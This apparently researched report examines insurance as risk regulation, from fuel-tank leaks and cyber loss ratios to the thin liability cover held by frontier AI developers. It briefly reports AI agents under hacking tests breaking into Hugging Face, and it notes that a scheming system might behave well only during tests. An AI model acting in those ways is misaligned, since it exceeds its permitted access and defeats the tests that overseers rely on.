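Premiums also look low given how often sites leaked. About 5.8% of Michigan's active sites leaked each year after the switch. At $125,000 per cleanup, that averages more than $7,000 per site a year. In 1997 three insurers quoted between $825 and $5,610 a year to cover a typical site with three tanks. Either the insurers were losing money or, more likely, they weren't paying for many of the leaks, perhaps because some had begun before the policies did.

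### The debate over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. They list the tools insurers use to make policyholders more careful:

- They charge less to safer customers and leave part of each loss with the policyholder.
- They refuse some customers and set safety codes for others.
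- They teach customers how to avoid losses. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste.
- They pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws, as car insurers did for airbags.

A regulator usually has to decide whether everyone must adopt a precaution. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue's condensed version for the Cato Institute, an insurer only needs to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk and lower the premium to match. Customers who can adopt it cheaply will do so, and the others can pay the higher price. Insurers benefit too, because they keep the money they would have paid out for any loss they prevent after selling a policy.

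The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that when insurers counteract moral hazard, they are mostly limiting a problem that insurance itself created. The tank study can't rule this out, because owners in all three states had insurance. It shows that owners take more care under risk-based premiums than under flat fees, but not whether they take more care than they would without insurance.

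Other studies come closer to answering that question. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drillers as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes where firms could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. *The Limits of Limited Liability* found that after a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' debts, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls. This supports the idea that firms take less care when someone else will bear the cost.

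Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers will pay to make customers safer. As Trout explains their argument, once one insurer has taught a customer to avoid accidents, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the teaching. American Nuclear Insurers can afford its site inspections and ratings partly because it has no rival to undercut it. Tank insurers mostly avoided this problem because they could reward owners for having double-walled tanks without teaching them anything.

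Liability insurers can also save money by reducing claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hiring lawyers who help keep damaging information out of court, and employment insurers coaching companies more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff fairly. A fuel leak is harder to dispute, because federal rules require the owner to report it and clean it up, and a soil sample can show that it happened.

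Insurers need risk to stay in business, and Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may even act to preserve long-term risks. Requiring tank owners to have insurance weakens that motive, because even the owner of a tank that will probably never leak must have cover.

Compulsory insurance doesn't always make people more careful. Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard among American drivers who bought car insurance. But another study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. In both the car and tank cases, people took more care when they could expect that to lower their premiums.

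### Pollution insurance in China

China introduced pollution liability insurance in 2007 and at first relied more on pressure than on requirements. Dezan Shira & Associates' *China Forces Compulsory Insurance on Heavy Polluters* (2013) reports that insured firms could get bank loans more easily, while uninsured firms risked poor environmental assessments and lower credit ratings.

The results have been mixed. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared places that adopted the insurance at different times and found that it significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat polluted water. The reduction was smaller where the government supervised firms strictly. Trout reads a 2023 study of emissions by Beibei Shi and colleagues as showing a weak improvement at best.

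Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit board firms to buy cover. The economists compared these firms with firms in other Shenzhen industries and in a neighbouring city that had no requirement. Violations of environmental rules fell by 0.48 a year per firm, or 72%, even though only about half the firms bought the insurance.

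The uninsured firms improved too, possibly because they expected to need insurance eventually and thought a bad record would raise the price. They might also have taken the requirement as a sign that inspectors were watching their industry. Insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, and the economists found some evidence that moral hazard explained the difference. The requirement seems to have improved firms' behavior mainly through the prospect of future premiums and scrutiny, while the cover itself slightly reduced the improvement.

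### Why pricing worked for tanks

Trout suggests that insurance does little to reduce frequent, minor pollution but can reduce catastrophic pollution, and he cites the tank studies as support. But tank leaks aren't catastrophes by his definition, which is a rare event that costs more than $100 million. The average leak cost about $125,000. Tank insurers also had several advantages that insurers of catastrophes lack.

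Tank insurers had many similar tanks to learn from, and leaks were common. At the leak rate for active sites after Michigan's switch, an insurer of 1,000 stations would see about 58 leaks in an average year, and between 43 and 73 in most years, so it could find out fairly quickly whether its prices were wrong. Nuclear insurers have had little besides Three Mile Island to learn from. Rust at one station also has almost nothing to do with rust at another, so a single event could not exhaust an insurer's capital.

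Insurers could also tell which tanks were more likely to leak. A study of several hundred Californian sites found that more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. A tank's age, material and number of walls are easy to check and hard to fake, and owners could change all three by replacing the tank.

Finally, the $1 million of required cover was eight times the average cost of a cleanup, so premiums could reflect most of the harm that owners might cause. A leak that ruins a town's water supply can cost much more than $1 million, but it usually starts with rust, as less costly leaks do. Premiums that persuaded owners to replace old tanks would therefore have prevented some of the worst leaks too, even though insurers would not have paid the full cost of those leaks.

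## How frontier AI developers are insured today

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. That is five times the highest reported figure for the AI cover held by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Neither company seems able to buy cover that would pay for a catastrophe. Many insurers have also won permission to exclude AI-related claims from the ordinary policies of businesses that use the companies' models.

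### What the developers have disclosed

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. American law requires companies that do this to disclose their risks to investors, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a rare public account of a frontier developer's insurance. The risks it lists include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

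Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

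The warning about AI catastrophe in Anthropic's IPO prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a disaster is, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Shareholders can sue over one they left out. The head of cyber insurance at the insurer Liberty nevertheless called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic had played the danger down, and notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

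Anthropic's more specific disclosures are better evidence. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, picks out three:

- Its insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.
- It has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's legal losses without any upper limit.
- Its directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers, is becoming more expensive.

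Since 2023, AI companies have offered business customers indemnities, mainly against copyright claims over what the models produce. These indemnities could matter most in a catastrophe. If 5,000 customers each faced a $2 million claim over the same fault, a developer that had promised to cover them would owe $10 billion.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its insurance than Anthropic. People familiar with its cover told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks through the broker Aon, Insurance Journal reported. Another person put the figure significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even the higher figure was only 0.5% of that. OpenAI has since filed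 confidentially for an initial public offering, according to CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so investors did not get a prospectus like Anthropic's at that point.

Large companies rarely publish their insurance limits, partly because a claimant who knows the limit may hold out for all of it. Little is public about AI cover at Google, Microsoft and Meta, but insurance probably matters less to them because of their profits. Meta had the smallest profit of the three in 2024, about $62 billion, which is roughly 200 times OpenAI's highest reported insurance limit.

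### Paying from their own funds

OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive insurer funded with investors' money. Anthropic was already using some of its own money for settlements in 2025. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford to do this. The copyright settlement comes to about 1.1% of the money on hand.

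Self-insurance makes sense for losses of that size for the same reasons it did for BP. An owner with $131 billion and logarithmic utility would pay only about 0.6% more than the expected loss to insure against a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1.5 billion. That margin is too small to cover any insurer's expenses.

But Anthropic may not have that money when a claim arrives. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its funds. A captive would help because money inside it is harder to spend on something else. But it wouldn't increase the total that the company and its investors can pay unless it bought reinsurance.

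A developer's market value isn't a reliable source of compensation. CBS News reported a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, but that value depends on sales the company hopes to make. If its models caused a disaster, investors would expect fewer sales, and OpenAI would have to raise money for victims just as its shares were losing value. BP's shares also fell sharply after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but it could still sell oil fields to raise money.

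### What liability cover would have to pay for

Claims against AI developers have mostly concerned copyright, but the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT have also sued OpenAI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites figures from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth starts from a very low base, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, but the number of lawsuits still more than doubled in 2025.

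California's suit against OpenAI involves harm closer to the kind people worry about with frontier AI. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

An insurance policy might pay little of what the state could win. California law forbids insurers to pay for a policyholder's wilful acts, or for penalties or restitution that the attorney general wins under the state's unfair competition law, a common basis for suits of this kind. If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, ordinary liability cover would be more likely to apply.

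Even then, the insurer and OpenAI could disagree about whether the policy covered the break-in, because liability policies generally cover carelessness but not harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack would strengthen a negligence claim, but if the evidence showed that OpenAI actually expected the attack, the insurer could refuse to pay. The agents could have attacked the target without anyone at OpenAI choosing it, and courts have little experience of deciding whose intention counts in such a case.

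In another suit, brought in November, a group of nonprofits asked a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced AI (Jones 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*). Liability insurance might pay the companies' lawyers, but it wouldn't replace the revenue they would lose if the court agreed.

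### The companies' positions on liability

Developers limit their liability to customers by contract. CSIS argues that these caps shift the remaining risk to businesses that use AI, and from them to consumers. A cap binds only people who agreed to it, so it doesn't protect a developer against claims from a third party like Hugging Face.

The companies have disagreed about how the law should treat catastrophes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that set safety duties for developers of the largest models and let the attorney general sue those who broke them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked the state to enforce less before harm occurred and to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Under its proposal, the quality of a company's safety plan would have helped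 decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

Liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer with $131 billion could pay only about a quarter of the damages from a $500 billion disaster.

Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by November 2026 Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Sellers thought the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. Eastland (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems* that the chief executives of both companies had also revived their calls for lawmakers and the industry to rein in AI development. Mandatory checks, unlike liability, work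 equally well on companies that couldn't pay for the harm they caused.

### How insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies

Most policies now in force predate the wide use of generative AI, so many don't mention it. CSIS says people generally agree that these policies cover AI, but another think tank warned that silence on AI could lead to disputed claims under several kinds of policy, including cyber insurance (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

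Insurers can remove doubt about whether a policy covers AI harms by adding an exclusion that says it doesn't. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. One version excludes every kind of harm that arises from generative AI. Another excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and the use of someone else's copyrighted work in an advertisement.

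Some insurers wrote their own AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted one that excludes any use of AI from policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its own. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

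An approved exclusion takes effect only when an insurer adds it to a customer's policy, so these figures probably overstate how much cover businesses have already lost. But the exclusions are spreading. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found them in general liability policies and in errors and omissions policies, which pay when a firm's professional mistakes cost its clients money. He adds that most businesses haven't checked whether their policies contain them. Like homeowners who think ordinary home insurance pays for floods, these businesses may wrongly assume they are covered.

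### Why one model's failure worries insurers

Insurers have two main reasons to avoid covering AI. They can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for or whether it has safeguards, so they can't charge careful customers less. Thousands of customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to many claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 1 in 200 chance a year of an AI mistake that uses up its whole limit. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20, so it could hold $20 million to pay them.

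Now suppose that half the businesses use the same model, and that a fault in it also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a full loss at all of them at once. The insurer's expected loss only doubles, from $10 million to $20 million a year. But the insurer will owe about $1 billion in the year the fault appears, and most of its premiums would have to pay for access to that money. The insurer may not even know that half its customers use the same model.

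Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). CSIS compares this danger to terrorism or a pandemic.

This explains the exclusions in customers' policies better than it explains OpenAI's small limit. An insurer that sells a developer $300 million of cover will never owe more than that under the policy, except perhaps for legal costs, however many people the model harms. The insurer could owe more if it also covers the developer's customers, because it would have to pay under both sets of policies after the same event.

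### The specialist policies on sale

A few insurers now sell cover that mentions AI explicitly. Most of it protects businesses that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models.

| Seller | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re, a large reinsurer | Cover for the performance of AI tools that it has evaluated, including one that screens mortgages |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within seven kinds of policy, since June 2026 |
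| Beazley | Cover that depends partly on answers to questions about how the customer manages AI |
| Cowbell | A separate liability policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf |
| Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Cover designed specifically for AI risks |

Cowbell's policy, announced in November 2026, is among the newest (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The startups in the table depend on established insurers to pay for losses. For example, insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, including Chaucer, have backed Armilla's policies.

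Munich Re's mortgage policy shows where AI insurance can work well. A screening tool makes many similar decisions, and an insurer can test it against past loans before setting a price. Its mistakes are frequent and fairly cheap, as leaks were for the insurers of fuel tanks. A general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways its developer didn't plan has none of these features.

CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could be enough for a shop whose chatbot offers the wrong discount, but Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, 30 times the higher limit.

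The AI insurance market could grow, as the cyber insurance market did. Insurers began to exclude internet risks in the late 1990s and built a separate market for cyber insurance in the 2010s. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, a long time compared with how quickly AI is changing.

### Why developers have so little cover

Insurers' reluctance clearly plays a part. Kalinich said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models, and EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much cover as they want. But $300 million isn't unusually low for a single company facing very large losses, since even American nuclear plants get only $500 million of liability cover from private insurers. If insurers understood AI better, they might offer developers a few hundred million dollars more, but probably not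 $50 billion.

Unclear liability is a weaker explanation for today's gaps in coverage. The copyright claims against Anthropic were specific enough to produce a $1.5 billion settlement, yet its insurance didn't cover the full amount. Uncertainty about liability probably matters more for catastrophes, because a developer that doubts it would be held liable has little reason to insure, and an insurer that can't predict how courts will rule has to charge more.

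Self-insurance is a good explanation for why a developer lacks cover for losses of a few billion dollars, at least if it has as much cash as Anthropic. It can't explain missing cover for a $500 billion disaster, because no developer could pay for one. A developer without that cover is leaving the risk with other people. Shavell showed that a company can do this deliberately and in its own interest, without misjudging the odds.

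Neglect of rare events seems the least likely explanation in Anthropic's case, since its leaders described the risk to investors and have asked for limits on AI development. But people who know about a risk may still not pay to insure against it. The experimental subjects who bid nothing for cover knew the exact odds. Neglect is a more plausible explanation for the many businesses that use AI and haven't checked their policies.

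These explanations predict different behaviour, so better records could separate them.

| Main reason for low cover | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Insurers' reluctance | Developers buy nearly everything insurers offer at a tolerable price, and their cover grows as soon as more becomes available |
| Unclear liability | Cover and prices change after a court ruling or new law settles who pays |
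| Sensible self-insurance | Developers turn down reasonably priced cover, set money aside for claims and could pay the losses they leave uninsured |
| Leaving the risk with others | Developers insure losses they could pay themselves but turn down fairly priced cover for larger ones |
| Neglect | Developers have no internal estimates of catastrophic losses, and buy more after an incident that taught them nothing new about the odds |

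If developers' cover rose after the Hugging Face break-in, it would be hard to tell whether they had neglected the risk before, because the break-in also gave them and their insurers new information about what AI agents might do. Brokers' files are better evidence because they show how much cover a developer asked for, what insurers quoted and what the developer turned down. Quotes for limits above a developer's own assets would be the most useful, if any developer has ever asked for them.

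## Whether insurers can price an AI catastrophe

An insurer that wanted to sell a frontier developer more cover would have to price it without any past AI catastrophe to learn from. Insurers faced a milder version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they began to cover data breaches. The record of cyber insurance since then is the closest comparison.

### Loss ratios in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for lawsuits after a data breach, business lost when computers fail, and ransomware attacks, which lock victims' files until they pay. Insurers judge their prices by the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and related legal costs. Trout takes a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign that prices may be too high to compete.

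| Year | US cyber loss ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks |
| 2019 | 44.9% | Ransomware claims begin to climb |
| 2020 | 67% | Ransomware claims surge |
| 2021 | 66% | Insurers raise prices sharply |
| 2022 | 43% (separate cyber policies only) | Higher prices take effect |
| 2024 | 48.7% | The CrowdStrike outage |
| 2025 | 53% | Prices fall while claims grow |

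The broker Aon calculated the ratios for 2017 to 2020, reported in Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*, and the one for 2021, reported in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022). The 2022 ratio comes from the rating agency Fitch, as reported by Carrier Management (2023), and the last two come from AM Best, as reported in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. The ratios cover slightly different sets of policies, so small differences between years mean little.

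Trout concludes that insurers had allowed for major incidents, because NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage barely changed the loss ratio. NotPetya is poor evidence for this. The destructive program spread through company networks in June 2017 and cost insurers more than $3 billion. About 85% of that fell on property policies not written with cyberattacks in mind, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*. The drug company Merck accounted for $2 billion, of which only $250 million came from cyber cover, according to Evans (2018) in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*. Insurers call the rest "silent" cover, because the policies neither mentioned the risk nor excluded it.

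If cyber insurers had paid the whole bill, they would have paid out more than the $2.25 billion that American insurers collected in cyber premiums in 2019, a figure from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The ratio for 2017 was low mostly because other insurers paid.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's widely used security software crashed computers around the world. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimates that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and expected losses of that size about once every two to six years. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect had been negligible, but they called the outage a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's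 outage, one year on*).

Cyber insurers have shown that they can pay for a moderately bad year. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that American insurers should expect a $30 billion cyber loss once in 250 years, more than three times the $9.1 billion of US cyber premiums in 2024. An insurer that charged nothing for that risk would still have a 92% chance of going 20 years without such a loss, and its loss ratios would look healthy throughout.

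The surge of 2020 and 2021 was a pricing failure. Trout attributes it to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because the loss ratio had already risen 12 points between 2017 and 2019. Actuarial Review quotes one observer who recalled underwriters (the staff who decide whether to cover a customer and at what price) offering a premium when they knew only the company's name.

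Insurers corrected the mistake quickly. Cyber premiums rose by an average of 96% in the year to the third quarter of 2021, and some insurers halved the amount they would pay for ransomware, according to Leader's Edge's *Ransoming the Insurance Industry*. NAIC's figures imply that the average premium per policy rose from about $685 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022. Cyber policies usually last a year, so an insurer that survives a bad year can raise its prices or change its terms, but one that underpriced a catastrophe might have no capital left to continue.

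American cyber insurers may be losing their pricing discipline again. By early 2026, they had cut prices for eight quarters in a row, although the loss ratio was rising and third-party claims were up 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Third-party claims can take years to settle, so insurers don't yet know the full cost of today's policies.

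### Accurate averages and crude individual prices

An insurer can collect the right total in premiums while mispricing individual policies. Suppose it covers 1,000 otherwise similar firms. Half have good security and expected losses of $5,000 a year, and the rest have poor security and expected losses of $15,000. If the insurer charges every firm $20,000, it collects $20 million and expects to pay $10 million in claims, a comfortable loss ratio of 50%. But a firm that goes from poor to good security cuts its expected claims by $10,000 a year and still pays the same premium.

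This is roughly how cyber insurance works, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. Most insurers set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry, which may keep the insurers solvent but gives customers little reason to improve their security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, in the hope that insurers would learn which defences worked and reward firms for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff think that this hope failed for several reasons:

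- Firms rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, so insurers didn't know how often the others happened. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old records less useful.
- Insurers rely on questionnaires. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, while leaving some old accounts without it.
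- Brokers and customers want light checks, and an insurer that insists on thorough ones may lose the business.
- Insurers often don't know which defences were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because lawyers don't want investigators to record that information.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to do worse than cyber insurers. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts agree even less about how to make AI safe than about how to secure a network, and few insurers employ people who could inspect a model. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could price crashes by self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, they would prefer governments to require reports, audits and tests, although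 they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

The two articles describe how insurers set prices, but they don't compare the security of insured and uninsured firms the way the fuel tank study compared leaks between states. Market data also can't show whether insurers make their customers safer. The number of cyber claims in the United States rose almost 40% in 2024 while the number of policies stayed level. This could mean that insurers hadn't made their customers much safer, but attackers may also have become more active.

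Sharkey and Abraham are more hopeful. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with small, limited policies and now thrives. That is a good reason to expect insurance for ordinary AI failures, but less so for catastrophes, which many cyber insurers still exclude. Schwarcz and Wolff cite state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples.

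### Trout's reply

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, but argues that even a crude price can discourage excessive activity. Premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment rise as its models are used more widely, so the company would pay for some of the added danger in advance. That might slow the race between developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and stands to gain if policymakers accept this argument, but he did the research before he joined and the company didn't fund it.

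Basing premiums on revenue or users works well only if deployment is a good measure of danger. For harms to customers it probably is, since a chatbot with twice as many users will give roughly twice as much bad advice. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing tests inside OpenAI, so they would not have raised such a premium at all. Some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI could also begin before a model goes on sale.

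Trout also argues that insurers can refuse cover to anyone who lacks specific safeguards. Cyber insurers now generally require multi-factor authentication, and some scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Insurers might also examine AI developers more closely than they do ordinary cyber customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention from insurers, and only a few companies build frontier models.

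An insurer that requires safeguards doesn't have to estimate exactly how much each one is worth, but it must still know that they work, and the customer must want the policy enough to comply. A company whose own funds are hundreds of times the coverage limit on offer can easily do without the policy. Many insurers are also excluding AI risks instead of requiring safeguards, a trend CSIS describes as "regulating by withdrawal".

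### Recognised and unimagined risks

Trout argues that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail when they haven't imagined it. He cites nuclear insurance as a success, although those premiums include a return on the insurer's capital, which makes it hard to infer a probability from them. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are his example of a risk insurers hadn't imagined, though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had given them some warning.

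The COVID-19 pandemic offers a better test, because only some of the insurers it struck had planned for one. By Trout's account, life insurers came through fairly well. They had models based on past epidemics, and European rules required them to hold capital against a new one. Business interruption insurers, who cover the income firms lose when they have to close, had not foreseen long lockdowns that shut whole economies, and they suffered heavy losses.

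Life insurers also had an easier risk to cover. Suppose a life insurer expects 4,000 of its million customers to die in a normal year. A pandemic that raises deaths by 20% adds 800 claims. Suppose another insurer covers 10,000 restaurants and expects fires and similar accidents to close 50 of them. A lockdown closes all 10,000, and claims rise two-hundredfold. Foresight would have helped the second insurer write an exclusion, but it could hardly have made the risk cheap to cover.

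Trout says many business interruption insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise. These insurers had recognised the risk but made a mistake in the contract. Similarly, the largest losses from NotPetya fell on policies that had never been priced for the risk. Insurers who think their ordinary policies exclude AI could make the same mistake.

The comparison therefore only partly supports Trout's rule. The reasoning could also be circular, because it is tempting to decide after a failure that nobody had imagined the risk. An AI catastrophe could count as either kind of risk. Insurers have heard that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but they may not have imagined the particular chain of events that leads to the first large claim.

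Trout proposes making insurers work through imagined disasters in detail, as the Treasury does each year for terrorism. This costs little and might at least show which policies would have to pay.

### Modelling a loss that has never happened

Insurers who lack claims data can build a model from causes. They list the ways a disaster could happen, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and then work out how much the policy would have to pay. For each scenario, the expected payout is

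p × q × min(D, L).

Here p is the yearly probability of the event, and q is the chance that the developer is legally responsible and the policy applies. D is the damage and L is the policy's limit, so the insurer pays whichever is smaller. The insurer adds up the scenarios to get the expected loss, then adds its loading.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works for a $300 million limit.

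| Scenario | Yearly chance | Chance the policy must pay | Damage | Expected payout | Expected damage the developer would owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to attack many companies | 1 in 50 | 30% | $1 billion | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| A model shuts down part of a power grid | 1 in 500 | 50% | $50 billion | $0.3 million | $50 million |
| A model helps someone start an epidemic | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | $1 trillion | $0.075 million | $250 million |
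| Total | | | | $2.2 million | $306 million |

The price of insuring against an AI catastrophe depends on loss estimates, and these vary widely even for cyberattacks, which modellers have studied for years. Trout found estimates for a cyber catastrophe in the United States that range from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since the lower figure includes only insured losses and the higher one includes five years of lost economic output. An AI insurer would have to choose between similar definitions and would know less about the probabilities than a cyber insurer does.

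Insurers could draw on records of smaller incidents, but companies have little reason to publicise their failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that insurers build a shared database and that governments require reports of severe incidents. Such records go out of date quickly because, according to the same report, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents.

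Safety tests are the most promising substitute for claims data. Testers can attack an AI system, a practice known as red-teaming, and count how often it fails. Trout notes that this costs far less than trying to make a nuclear plant fail, and his report with Koyejo recommends using test scores much as insurers use past claims.

Tests work best for failures that happen fairly often. If testers run 10,000 trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users do the same kind of task a million times a day, there could still be about 300 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and Trout admits that the problem becomes harder if an AI system schemes against its creators, because it might behave well only during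 tests.

People in the industry have begun to organise this work, but most of it is still to be done. The 2026 report has contributors from the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, Moody's, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, though they don't all endorse every claim in it. It predicts that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Among other tasks, it calls for formal scenarios for AI catastrophes and models of how many policies one event could affect. It advises that, until these exist, insurers should exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as claims that follow a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. It proposes special institutions and government backstops for the largest dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

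The report also gives a reason to doubt current prices. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys differed in their respondents and questions, but underwriters who overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk will charge too little.

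### What a quoted premium implies

The nearest thing to a market price for catastrophic AI cover comes from Trout's conversations with insurers. He reports that a few large insurers might sell a frontier developer a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects that insurers would not offer limits much above $500 million. By comparison, companies typically pay between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance.

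At these rates, a $300 million limit, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, would cost between $18 million and $30 million a year. If the premium is three times the expected loss, a multiple a little above the long-run average for catastrophe bonds, the insurer expects to pay $6 million to $10 million a year. That implies a 2% to 3.3% chance of a full payout each year.

As with the nuclear premiums, the implied chance depends heavily on the assumed loading:

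| What the premium has to cover | Implied yearly chance at $18 million | Implied yearly chance at $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| The expected loss and nothing else | 6% | 10% |
| Three times the expected loss | 2% | 3.3% |
| Ten times the expected loss | 0.6% | 1% |
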